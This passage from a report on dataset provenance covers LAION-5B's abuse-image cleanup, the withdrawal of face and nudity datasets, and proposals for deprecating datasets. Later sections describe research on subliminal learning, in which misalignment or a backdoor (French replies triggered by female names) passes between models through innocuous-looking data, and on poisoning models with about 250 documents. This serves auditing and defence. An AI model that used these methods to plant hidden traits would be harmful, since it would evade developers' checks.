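The number of links LAION could remove depended heavily on whose lists it had. The IWF was its partner before the audit, and with the IWF's list alone LAION would have removed 18 links. Thiel's list, which came from a search of this dataset, was tiny compared with C3P's 14 million hashes but matched more links.

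LAION also removed links at the request of Human Rights Watch, which had sent it 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children. These pictures were legal, so LAION could look at them. It confirmed the problem in only some cases but removed every link that matched.

### Whether 2,236 is an upper bound

LAION describes 2,236 as "a strict upper bound" on the links to potential CSAM known to the IWF and C3P in July 2024. It argues that many of the matched links must be dead, because these organisations work to get known images taken offline. It subtracts the 1,008 links that Thiel had found live from the 2,236 and estimates that the remaining 1,228 are dead.

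The general argument is reasonable, but the subtraction would work only if Thiel had tested every link, and he tested only a small part of the dataset. Some of the 1,228 may have been live links that he never checked, or that he suspected but nobody had validated.

Elsewhere in the announcement, LAION goes further and calls 2,236 the upper limit for suspected CSAM links in the whole original dataset, which it says refutes suggestions of "many thousands". Exact hashes cannot support that claim, because they miss every image that the organisations have never seen and every known image that a website has resized or re-encoded. Carlini and colleagues' figures for Conceptual Captions show that 62% of the pictures still online after five years had a different hash. Duplicates are another problem, because removing one copy of an abuse image by its exact hash leaves any copy that differs by a single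 byte. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), which introduces a dataset built from the cleaned version of LAION-5B, cites an estimate of 700 million duplicates in the original.

LAION also computed the hashes at least six months after it built the dataset, by either of the dates it has given. According to the datasheet, LAION filtered the data between September 2021 and January 2022, while the 2024 announcement refers to crawl data up to September 2022. If a picture went offline before LAION computed the hashes, LAION could not hash it, but developers who had downloaded the dataset early may have trained on it.

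LAION's own counts allow a rough check with a method biologists use to estimate a lake's fish population from two separate catches. C3P's list matched about 625 of Thiel's 1,714 links, or 36%. If it also matched 36% of all the suspected images that LAION had hashed, its 1,129 matches would imply about 3,100 in total. This estimate could be too low, because C3P had checked Thiel's finds and may have added them to its list, which would inflate the overlap. It could be too high if Thiel's list included harmless pictures. The estimate gives no reason to treat 2,236 as the maximum.

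For people who trained models on the original dataset, the number is closer to a minimum. All but one of the matches came from image hashes, which LAION could compute only if it had the files. Those links had therefore led to the listed files at some point up to March 2023, even if they were dead by 2024. A developer who downloaded an image before its link died may still have it, although someone downloading the dataset today could not get it from that link.

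### Removing millions of links to hide two thousand

If LAION had removed only the 2,236 links, anyone could have compared the old and new versions and obtained a list of addresses for abuse images. Many people had the original, and sites such as Hugging Face keep a public history of each dataset's changes. Thiel told Hendrix that he had begun the project hoping just to remove the bad links, but had concluded that the datasets would need a much more drastic change.

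LAION made one by removing a large number of other links as well. Its classifier had given every image a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to be sexual. LAION released two versions:

| Version | Extra links removed | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Re-LAION-5B-research | Score above 0.95 and suspicious keywords in the text | 65 million |
| Re-LAION-5B-research-safe | Score above 0.45 | 176 million |

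The second row includes the first. LAION chose the stricter limit of 0.95 after seeing how the matched images scored, and built the keyword filter from recommendations by child protection organisations. It chose 0.45 because, in earlier inspections, that value had been low enough to remove most sexual images.

The wider removals probably take out some abuse images that were on nobody's list, which partly makes up for the limits of exact hashes. They also hide the known images among the other removed links, because only about one in 29,000 of the links removed in the first version was a hash match. Many lawful pictures are lost as well, though the 65 million removed links are only 1.1% of the dataset.

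Someone with an old copy of LAION-5B can now clean it by deleting every item whose link is not in Re-LAION-5B, along with any pictures downloaded from those links. LAION calls this comparison a "diff". The holder does not learn which of the deleted items were illegal and does not need to download the remaining pictures again. The same method works on smaller datasets made from LAION-5B. This matters because Carlini and colleagues found that people seldom downloaded the largest datasets whole and more often used subsets.

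The method works only if the old copy still includes its links. A developer who saved only pictures and captions has nothing to compare with the new list. Hashes may not help, since img2dataset can resize pictures as it saves them.

LAION gives the size of Re-LAION-5B as 5,526,641,167 pairs, about 320 million fewer than the original 5.85 billion, and neither 65 million nor 176 million accounts for the gap. Both numbers seem to have been calculated as percentages of a rounded total, not counted, but rounding could explain only a small part of the difference. A holder who runs the comparison may therefore delete far more pairs than the announcement suggests without finding out why. The dataset's page would be a natural place to explain this, but the page for the English part of the research-safe version has no dataset card.

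The comparison helps only people who know about it and choose to use it. LAION had urged everyone to delete or clean the original in December 2023, but most holders had no safe way to clean it until the following August. Even then, LAION could not make them do so, and copies remained in circulation. Hugging Face disabled at least one copy that another user had uploaded. Its notice, *Access to this dataset has been disabled*, directs visitors to the new version.

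### LAION's complaint about late notice

LAION says it first heard of the Stanford report from Bloomberg journalists, one day before publication. It argues that Thiel should have followed the usual practice for security flaws, in which researchers tell the responsible organisation first and give it time to act. It says Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months while the dataset stayed online.

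The history of the hashes supports LAION's general point. Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets they had studied, and six adopted their recommendation. Each month of delay in taking LAION-5B offline also probably added several complete copies, since they cautiously estimated that people downloaded the English part in full at least seven times a month.

On the other hand, private reports about LAION-5B had not worked well. The one from August 2022 went unanswered for seven months, and Thiel said that the person who brought him the problem could not get anyone to act. Earlier notice could have stopped some new downloads, but it would not have recovered existing copies.

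### The models trained on the original

Developers had already used LAION-5B widely when LAION withdrew it. The best-known models trained on it are Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators that anyone can download. Thiel told Hendrix that the early versions had trained on a broad cross-section of the dataset, including images with high scores for sexual content. In response to the report, Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, told 404 Media that its own models had trained on a filtered subset and that another company, Runway, had released version 1.5. Google said it had trained only its first Imagen research model on LAION-400M and had never released that model.

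Thiel thought the models did more harm than the dataset. His report recommended that sites stop offering models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless they had added safeguards, and he estimated that there were probably thousands of these models. Fortune (2023) reported that he also wanted anyone with a training set built from LAION-5B to delete it or have it cleaned. At the end of December 2023, he knew of no model that had been taken down. When Hugging Face disabled the multilingual part of the original dataset at LAION's request, LAION's page there still listed models trained on it, one of which had about 5,900 recent downloads.

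Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page in August 2024, but by then other people had copied and extended it. In a case study Partnership on AI (2024) published that November, Thorn reported that models based on version 1.5 were still the most popular way to generate CSAM in dark-web communities devoted to child abuse.

Cleaning the dataset did not change these models' weights. It is also unclear how different the models would have been if LAION had removed the 2,236 links before anyone trained on them. Thiel's report says that the abuse images probably had some influence, but that a model can also combine what it learns from lawful sexual images of adults and ordinary pictures of children. For a new model, removing most sexual images may therefore matter more than removing the known illegal ones, and only the research-safe version does both.

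It is now hard to tell which models used either version. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that developers have become wary of disclosing their training data, which makes reliance on LAION hard to assess. Public labels can also mislead. LAION's Hugging Face page for the cleaned English data lists idefics-80b-instruct among the models trained on it, but Hugging Face released that model in August 2023, a year before the cleaned data existed.

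## Withdrawn image datasets that stayed in use

Companies often keep their training data secret, but academic researchers usually name theirs in their papers. Anyone can therefore count how often researchers use a dataset after its makers withdraw it. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) counted these uses for MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, two image datasets of people that their makers took offline in April 2019.

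Microsoft researchers released MS-Celeb-1M in 2016 for work on face recognition. They chose 100,000 people from a list of a million supposed celebrities and gathered about 10 million pictures of them from the web. According to *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020), the researchers defined "celebrity" so broadly that the dataset included journalists and privacy advocates who had never agreed to be in it. DukeMTMC, from the same year, consists of video from cameras on Duke University's campus. Developers used it to test software that follows people from one camera to the next. Both datasets were withdrawn after an investigation by Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace drew attention to the lack of consent and to the companies using the data, including some with ties to mass surveillance.

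### Counting uses after withdrawal

Peng and colleagues also studied a third dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild, which its makers had not withdrawn. They searched papers for derivatives of all three and found 41, including both datasets and pre-trained models, which other developers can download and build on. They then used Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, to list papers that cited the originals or the most-cited derivatives. They found 1,393 papers for DukeMTMC, 1,404 for MS-Celeb-1M and 7,732 for Labeled Faces in the Wild. Peng read about a fifth of the papers in each of the first two groups and 400 in the third, 946 different papers in all, and recorded which dataset or model each had used.

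Some derivatives made only small changes, such as removing mislabelled pictures from MS-Celeb-1M. But 21 of the 41 made a new application possible. One added masks to the pictures in Labeled Faces in the Wild so that developers could work on recognising people who cover their faces. Another, DukeMTMC-ReID, contains pictures of individual people cropped from the Duke videos. Developers use it for re-identification, or recognising the same person in different pictures. A program could do all the cropping using the original makers' labels, so this derivative took far less work to produce than a new dataset. DukeMTMC-ReID became much more popular than the original.

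The sample contained 73 uses of DukeMTMC in papers published in 2020, the year after its withdrawal. Of these, 72 were through derivative datasets, including 63 through DukeMTMC-ReID. MS-Celeb-1M had 54 uses that year: 11 of the original, 17 of derivative datasets and 26 of pre-trained models. The sample covered about a fifth of the papers, so the full lists would contain roughly 365 uses of DukeMTMC and 270 of MS-Celeb-1M.

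These totals are probably too low, because Peng and colleagues had no systematic way to find every derivative and looked only at published research. However, some of the 2020 papers may describe work that researchers finished before April 2019, though this is more plausible for papers from early in the year than for those from the end.

### Why the withdrawals did not reach users

Neither Microsoft nor the Duke team posted a notice explaining the withdrawal or asked people to stop using the data. The DukeMTMC address stopped working, and the MS-Celeb-1M site contained only filler text, so a researcher who followed an old link could easily have assumed that the website was broken. Several people asked on Reddit where else they could get the files. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". A creator of DukeMTMC apologised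 in Duke's student newspaper for breaking the university's research ethics rules by recording outdoors and by releasing the data without protections.

A notice on the original page would still have missed many users, because they had no reason to go there. Among the sampled papers that used DukeMTMC-ReID, 63 cited only the derivative, 29 cited only the original and 50 cited both. Only six of the 60 papers that Peng's team checked for a link to the data had one. Dataset names were often unclear too. Several cleaned versions of MS-Celeb-1M circulated under labels such as "ms1m-v1" and "ms1m-v2", and one GitHub user posted a list of which names seemed to refer to the same data. In 42 of 446 cases, Peng's team could not tell which dataset a paper had used.

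Closing the MS-Celeb-1M site also removed the dataset's licence, which had forbidden anyone to redistribute the dataset or its derivatives. Peng and colleagues could find the licence only in a web archive. They also found 21 GitHub repositories offering models trained on the data. Three repeated the original restriction to non-commercial use, nine had licences that allowed commercial use, and nine had no licence. Some people who published these models may never have seen the original terms.

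The makers of Tiny Images were much clearer when they withdrew it in 2020. After researchers found slurs among its labels, the makers published a letter that explained the problem and asked everyone to stop using the dataset and delete their copies. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021) reports that Tiny Images was still circulating. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard datasets for testing image classifiers that were drawn from Tiny Images, also remained in use. The letter may have persuaded some people to stop, but neither research team measured its effect.

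Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data, had a copy of MS-Celeb-1M less than two months after Microsoft removed the original.

### NudeNet

The same site had offered NudeNet, a dataset that developers use to train programs to detect nudity, since June 2019. It contains more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported that nearly 680 of the images were known or suspected abuse material or other harmful images of minors. More than 120 showed victims whom the Centre could identify or already knew. The total, about one image in a thousand, excludes any abuse images that were new to the Centre, because its staff did not search for those.

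The Centre also found more than 250 academic works that had cited NudeNet, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Its staff looked at 50 of these, of which 13 had used the dataset and 29 the classifier or model. Someone who downloaded only the classifier never had the images, so a request to delete them would not apply.

The Centre got NudeNet withdrawn by sending a removal notice to the administrators of Academic Torrents. By the time of the announcement, the identified images were no longer available there. A torrent site gives each user a small file containing hashes of the dataset's pieces, and the user's computer downloads the pieces from other people who already have them. The administrators can therefore remove the listing, but they cannot delete the copies on users' computers or stop those users from sharing them by other means.

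This system also makes correction awkward. Removing a single image changes the hashes, so a cleaned version of NudeNet would be a new torrent, and people with the old one would have no reason to notice it. Complete copies from the same torrent are identical, though, so exact hashes would find the 680 images in any copy whose owner had not altered the files. But publishing a list of just those hashes would let every owner identify the files that showed abuse. LAION reduced this danger by removing millions of other links along with the illegal ones.

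#### The developer who lost his Google account

The Centre began its investigation after a tip from Mark Russo, an independent developer. Russo was making an app that detects nudity on a user's own device, and he wanted to test it on NudeNet. When he unzipped the dataset into his Google Drive, Google's automated checks detected abuse images. He came forward after reading 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*, and the outlet covered his story that December in *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*.

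On 31 July 2025 Google locked his account, telling him that the contents severely violated its policies and "might be illegal". He lost access to 14 years of email and to the Google services that ran his apps and their advertising. He appealed the same day, explaining that the images came from what he believed was a reputable research dataset of adult content. Google rejected that appeal and a second one. He also reported the dataset to NCMEC and the Canadian Centre. Google restored his account only after 404 Media asked it about the case, and admitted that its review "should have determined that the user's upload was non-malicious".

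Russo learned about the images from Google's ban, so Google did not ban him for reporting them. The case also does not show that Google's scan misidentified them. Google says in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* that it compares uploads with confirmed abuse images, which makes false matches rare. But a correct match does not show why someone has a file. Russo had an innocent explanation, and Google twice failed to accept it on appeal.

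NudeNet was especially risky to audit because anyone who downloads it has the pictures themselves, including any illegal ones, and most developers cannot screen them first. Thiel, by contrast, could have a service check LAION-5B's links. Russo did not suspect illegal material, so he had no reason to refer the dataset to a child protection organisation instead of downloading it. People had used NudeNet for six years, and Russo was the only one 404 Media knew of whose report had led to its removal. Fewer people will audit datasets if they expect to lose their accounts for doing so.

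### What a withdrawal record needs

For a withdrawal notice to last and reach users, the dataset first needs a *persistent identifier*, a code that stays with it even if its website closes. Academic articles already have one, the digital object identifier (DOI). The code never changes, but its owner can update the web address and other details registered under it, so makers who withdraw a dataset can delete the files and point the DOI to an explanation. The identifier is useful only if papers and derivatives cite it. None of the 38 datasets whose management Peng and colleagues examined had a DOI.

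A provenance record also needs a version number, because many datasets change without changing their names. The makers of ImageNet, a widely used image collection, removed more than 600,000 pictures in 2019 after criticism of the labels for people, and in 2021 they blurred faces that appeared incidentally. Older copies still circulate, so if a paper mentions only "ImageNet", a reader cannot tell whether the work used the removed pictures. Researchers also found that up to 10% of the test images in the CIFAR collections had duplicates in the training images. They released a corrected version called ciFAIR, but many people went on using the original.

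A stated reason for withdrawing a dataset lets the makers of derivatives decide whether the problem affects their own datasets. If the people in a video never agreed to its release, cropping the frames does not fix that, so DukeMTMC-ReID has the same problem as DukeMTMC. If the only fault is offensive labels, a derivative that uses the pictures with new labels may have fixed it. Luccioni and colleagues accept that the makers of a withdrawn dataset may have to leave out some legal details to avoid admitting liability.

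The list of known derivatives is the hardest part to complete. The makers of DukeMTMC and Labeled Faces in the Wild kept such lists on their websites, but Peng and colleagues found them far from complete. They suggest that makers require permission for new derivatives, except for types approved in advance. This would give the makers a list but add work for people who already get little credit for producing datasets. Some makers told the team that expecting people to look after datasets long-term might discourage them from creating any at all.

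Finally, the makers need a way to notify users, which they have to set up before release. Luccioni and colleagues illustrate this with FaceFeels, an invented dataset of six million pictures of faces. The lab that made it allows downloads only by people with a university email address, and keeps the addresses. When the lab withdraws the dataset, it emails everyone on the list. It also asks another site that has a copy to remove the files within 30 days and leave a notice in their place. People could download NudeNet without giving their details, so there was no such list of its users.

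### The proposed framework and its adoption

Luccioni and colleagues call the process *deprecation* and propose a standard report with six parts:

- the reasons for it;
- a plan for carrying it out, including which derivatives it affects;
- a way to appeal;
- a timeline;
- rules for access afterwards;
- a check before publication.

The FaceFeels lab gives users 30 days to ask for an exception and promises a decision within 15 days. Each dataset would also have a DOI. A major conference or professional body would keep a central public list of reports, where people could also report problems in datasets made by others.

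The publication check would require authors to confirm that they had not used a deprecated dataset, and a conference could reject papers that broke the rule. The check could have caught many uses of DukeMTMC-ReID if the central list had named the derivative as well as the original. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge that it would not affect private copies or companies that never publish their work.

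Most of the evidence of the framework's adoption by 2026 is other people recommending it or something similar. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) advises readers to follow it. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) proposes a standard deprecation report on a page linked to the dataset's DOI, and notes that deprecated datasets still appear in peer-reviewed papers. Wu, Ajmani and colleagues write in *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* that it is uncertain whether researchers manage datasets consistently. Curty (2025) proposes a separate framework for research datasets in *Managing Retractions and their Afterlife*.

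Some catalogues offer a partial remedy. *Deprecate datasets*, a guide from Luxembourg's national data service (LNDS), explains how managers can label a dataset as unsuitable for new work while keeping its history visible. The label warns people who look in that catalogue, but not those who got a copy elsewhere.

NudeNet was withdrawn four years after the framework appeared, and outsiders produced the public record of the withdrawal. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1349* gives the case a permanent number and a short description, and the Canadian Centre's announcement gives the counts. Neither source lists the dataset's derivatives or includes instructions for cleaning existing copies.

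### Keeping evidence for later auditors

Withdrawing a dataset can also make it harder to investigate the harm it did. Peng and colleagues quote the researchers Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, who warn that people need to be able to study the datasets behind systems in everyday use, including datasets that have disappeared. For example, if a face recognition system keeps confusing two people, an auditor may want to see which pictures of them were in its training data.

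Researchers used face pictures from Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets, to train a model to predict strokes, but many of the pictures were of people with Bell's palsy, a different cause of facial paralysis. According to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*, Kaggle took the dataset down and the journal *Scientific Reports* retracted the paper, stating that the dataset "can no longer be verified". Other papers using problematic Kaggle datasets have appeared since. An auditor would now need someone's private copy to find out how many of the stroke pictures were wrong.

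This is a good reason to keep a copy, but a weak reason to leave a dataset online for anyone to train on. Luccioni and colleagues' framework allows makers to keep a restricted copy. The FaceFeels lab would give access to researchers auditing the dataset's effects and refuse anyone who wanted to train a face or emotion recognition system. But the lab would then be deciding who could examine its own mistakes, so an independent archive would be a better place to keep the copy.

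Neither a lab nor an ordinary archive could legally keep the illegal images in NudeNet. The makers could still preserve the file names, source addresses and hashes under restricted access, and publish the number of images removed. An auditor would need an organisation with legal permission to hold the abuse images, such as the Canadian Centre, to test how they had affected the NudeNet classifier.

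## Training data written by other models

A dataset written by a language model can change the behaviour of models trained on it even when a reader would find nothing wrong with any item. In NudeNet, by contrast, anyone who opened the right file could see the problem.

Developers often fine-tune one model, the *student*, on answers written by another, the *teacher*. This method, called *distillation*, is a cheap way to pass on a large model's skills. In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also pick up a trait of its teacher, such as a preference for owls, from data with no visible connection to the trait. They called this *subliminal learning*, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026.

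### The owl experiment

Cloud and colleagues used a system prompt, an instruction that applies to a whole conversation, to make GPT-4.1 favour owls. They had this teacher model produce lists of numbers, made sure the data contained nothing else, and fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-4.1, the student, on the lists without ever giving it the owl instruction. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that students trained this way mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time. The figure was 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite, so training on lists of numbers does not produce the preference by itself.

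The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote computer code. In another version, the teacher was misaligned, meaning it tended to behave harmfully. The researchers removed numbers with negative associations, but the student still gave harmful answers.

One possible explanation is that the model associates certain numbers with owls. Cloud's team tested this by shuffling the teacher's numbers across all its answers, which kept the numbers but destroyed their order. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) recounts that this sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, a smaller model. The effect also depended on the student, since an owl-loving GPT-4.1 did not pass its preference to a model from Alibaba's Qwen family (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Owls*).

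### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also offered a mathematical explanation, which is easiest to follow in a simplified form. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its own weights change by *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ, where *η* is a positive number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying the two changes together shows whether they point the same way:

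Δ · (*ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ) = *η*‖*J*Δ‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never steps away from the teacher. It steps at least partly towards the teacher unless *J*Δ is zero, which would mean the teacher's outputs on these inputs had not changed. The argument holds even if the inputs have nothing to do with owls. But if the student starts from different weights than the teacher did, most of the difference between their outputs comes from the different starting points, and the proof no longer applies.

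The proof covers only the first training step, and real training takes many. As *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out, it does not guarantee that later steps will also move the student towards the teacher. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, checked what happens later by repeating one of Cloud's smaller experiments 100 times. A teacher network learned to recognise handwritten digits. It had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones that stood for nothing. A student with the same starting weights then learned to copy only the spare outputs, on images of random noise. It then identified 55.3% of real digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

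Kitkana and Arora compared each of the student's training steps with the step that would most improve its digit recognition. Their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. But the similarity was positive on 78% of steps, and the small effects accumulated. When the researchers removed the part of every step that pointed towards better digit recognition, the student copied the spare outputs as well as before but recognised only 10.1% of digits. A developer could use this as a defence only if they knew which trait to remove.

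### How far the effect extends

Later experiments give conflicting results on how easily subliminal learning occurs. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed it to LoRA, a common method that reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning by training small add-on matrices instead of all the model's weights. The matrices' *rank* determines how many numbers they contain. In a Qwen model that originally named wolves in 8.9% of its answers, that share rose to 50.4% at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512. Fine-tuning all the weights did not transfer preferences. Changing the system prompt between training and testing largely removed the effect.

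Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, replied that earlier comparisons had used the same learning rate (how far the weights move at each step) for every rank. With the best rate for each rank and enough data, the preference transferred at all ranks and also when Feng trained all the weights, although this took up to a million examples. Forty passes over 10,000 distinct examples worked less well than two passes over 25,800. This is evidence against the claim that LoRA is necessary. Feng did not vary the system prompt, so Nief and colleagues' other finding, that the effect is fragile, still stands. The need for data also limits the effect in practice, since demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples (*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, 2026).

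Tang and colleagues disputed the need for a shared starting point. They trained small models to prefer an animal, had them write numbers, and trained student models on those numbers. They then counted how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
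| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo models with different starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Using a different model as the teacher therefore seems to reduce the risk greatly without removing it. Pythia's strongest transfers between different models often followed training so long that the student's general command of language also got worse. Tests that use lists of numbers may also understate the risk of training on ordinary text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which preferences passed between different models when the teacher answered a broad range of questions.

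Most of these experiments involve harmless preferences, but Dubiński and colleagues tried to transfer more complicated traits. They fine-tuned a Qwen model to count letters, then had it answer 11,000 instructions unrelated to counting. Training on those answers raised a student model's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%, or to 59.8% when the team trained only certain parts of both models. A control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%.

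They also transferred a *backdoor*, a hidden response to a particular trigger. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. After training on the teacher's numbers, the student did so for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none with male names. That student had learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which a downloaded text dataset usually lacks. They did transfer the backdoor using the text alone, but needed a different kind of teacher and 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000.

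*Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* reports that nobody can yet reliably predict which traits will transfer. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that a system prompt such as "You love cats" has much the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers, a *steering vector*, to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector. Of 16 animals, those whose vectors most changed a model's stated preferences tended to transfer best. But someone has to think of a trait before testing for it, and Dubiński and colleagues could not fully reproduce their student's counting with a single vector.

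### What an audit of the text would miss

An auditor who read every line of the owl data would see only numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) concludes that standard auditing of the input data would not catch the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which preserved 40 to 92% of the effect in Pythia models but only 5 to 36% in OLMo models. Where frequencies carry much of the effect, an auditor might detect it by looking for unusual ones. But the auditor would need numbers from an unbiased copy of the same model for comparison, and so would have to know which model wrote the data.

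Testing the finished student can also miss traits it learned from the teacher. In one of Feng's runs, the model's probability for the word "cat" rose steadily for a thousand training steps, but the model almost never named a cat in its answers. A backdoor is even harder to find by testing because the tester has to happen on the trigger. Traits can also appear where nobody thinks to look. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes training 56 students on numbers alone, and 53 of them then represented unrelated images as closer to the teacher's trait.

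*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar but much more visible problem, in which OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality had favoured these words, and the habit spread to answers without that personality. OpenAI thinks it reinforced the habit by reusing model-written answers as fine-tuning data. Staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing the words. They removed such examples from later training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before they found the cause. The search worked because the trait was a set of words, and staff would have had nothing to search for if the same process had spread a preference through lists of numbers.

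### Recording the generating model

A record of which model wrote the data would at least show a developer where there is a risk. Someone about to fine-tune a Qwen model on answers from another copy of it could test that copy for unwanted traits, or use answers from an unrelated model. But a record giving only the model and version would not have distinguished the teacher that favoured owls from the one with no favourite, because both were GPT-4.1.

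| Field | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Model and exact version, including any fine-tuning | Traits transfer most strongly to students built from the same model |
| All prompts, including the system prompt | A prompt can give the teacher the trait |
| Sampling settings | They affect which answers the model writes and how varied they are |
| Filters, and any model that scored or chose items | Selection can create a preference by itself |
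| Earlier generations | The teacher may have learned the trait from another model's output |

In merged collections, each item needs its own link to this information, or nobody will be able to remove one model's answers.

The record should include the filters because a dataset made from harmless material can still be harmful. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used numbers from an ordinary random number generator, with no teacher model. They calculated which numbers would push a model towards or away from naming a certain animal as its favourite, then excluded some of them from what the model learned. This changed which animal the model named. Feng used a model with an owl prompt to select the top 5% of existing pairs of answers, then trained a student on them, and the student came to prefer owls. A record listing only who wrote those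 answers would have left out the model used to select them.

Sampling settings helped Feng find a flaw in a dataset released by Blank and colleagues. The group's published code used the same random seed for each of roughly 30,000 requests, which made the answers less varied than they should have been. The first numbers in the answers were about as varied as random picks from 100 values, compared with nearly 800 values in freshly generated data. Without the code, Feng could have noticed the repetition but would have had to guess the cause.

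Dataset cards seldom contain all these fields. Hugging Face's template has a place for whoever produced the source data, where a maker could name a model, but no separate fields for prompts, sampling settings or earlier generations. Most of the cards that Lang Oreamuno and colleagues sampled did not name the producers, though the sampling took place before many of today's model-written datasets existed. The licence sometimes gives a clue. A dataset under OpenAI's terms of use probably contains some output from an OpenAI model, but the terms do not show which version produced it or with what prompts.

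Developers' own disclosures can be incomplete too. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) names GPT-5.4 as one source of the model-written data. It also mentions specialised internal and third-party models without naming them, and gives no prompts or specific filters for this data. Even one name can be a useful lead, because users had noticed that GPT-5.4 often mentioned goblins. But OpenAI has not said which model wrote the goblin examples in GPT-5.5's data.

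### Deliberate poisoning and false records

Subliminal learning can happen by accident, but people can also put harmful material into training data on purpose. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to create a backdoor in models of every size tested. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters and were trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large datasets harder to poison.

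If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest of these datasets had 260 million documents, about one in a million of which was malicious. A random sample of 10,000 documents would have about a 1% chance of including a malicious one.

The result may not apply to every model or behaviour. The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters and about 20 training tokens per parameter. Leading models are much larger, and developers often use far more text for a model's size. Olmo 3's training mix, for example, contained about 6 trillion tokens. Souly and colleagues tried other proportions of malicious text only in smaller experiments. A behaviour more complicated than the backdoors they tested might also require more documents. They put the documents directly into the training data, so the experiment does not measure how many a developer's filters would remove.

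A truthful source record can make the search for such documents manageable. Suppose a website admits that intruders altered its pages in March, and a crawler collected 20,000 of the 260 million documents from the site that month. If the record gives each document's source address and date, a developer can pull out those 20,000, which a small team could read in about 1,000 hours. Without a record, the developer would have to search all 260 million, which would take about 13 million hours to read.

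But the record was just as accurate before the site admitted the problem, and nothing in it indicated the problem. A source address shows where a document came from, not whether it is harmless, and the address can later lead to something different, as with the links in LAION-5B. Similarly, a record that accurately names a well-known model as the author doesn't show that the model has no unwanted traits.

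A false provenance record can mislead a developer searching for malicious data. If an attacker lists a trusted site as the source of a malicious document, a developer who removes everything attributed to the real source will miss it. Hashes don't prevent this, because they show only that a file hasn't changed since someone computed the hash. For a web page, an auditor can compare the document with Common Crawl's copy from the stated address and date, if there is one. Model-written text has no such public archive, so an auditor would need logs from whoever ran the model. A supplier could also hide one system prompt and leave the rest of the record accurate.

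Honest mistakes can do similar damage. Tang and colleagues planned to use a published set of Pythia models labeled as having different starting weights. They discovered that the models had not used different random seeds for those weights, and had to train two replacements. If they had trusted the labels, they might have treated transfer between models with the same starting weights as evidence that transfer doesn't require them.

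## Open corpora whose documents can be traced, and models already trained on them

Source code is easier to trace than most training data because programmers already keep it in systems that record its history. Much of the world's public code is on GitHub, in folders called *repositories* that each belong to a named user or organisation. Git, the software that tracks changes to these folders, gives every saved state of a repository (a *commit*) its own hash. A dataset maker who copies the repository, owner and commit hash along with the code gets a provenance record for each file with almost no extra work.

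BigCode, a research collaboration led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, did this for The Stack, a dataset for training models that write code. It also gave programmers a way to have their code removed.

### Tying files to repositories and licences

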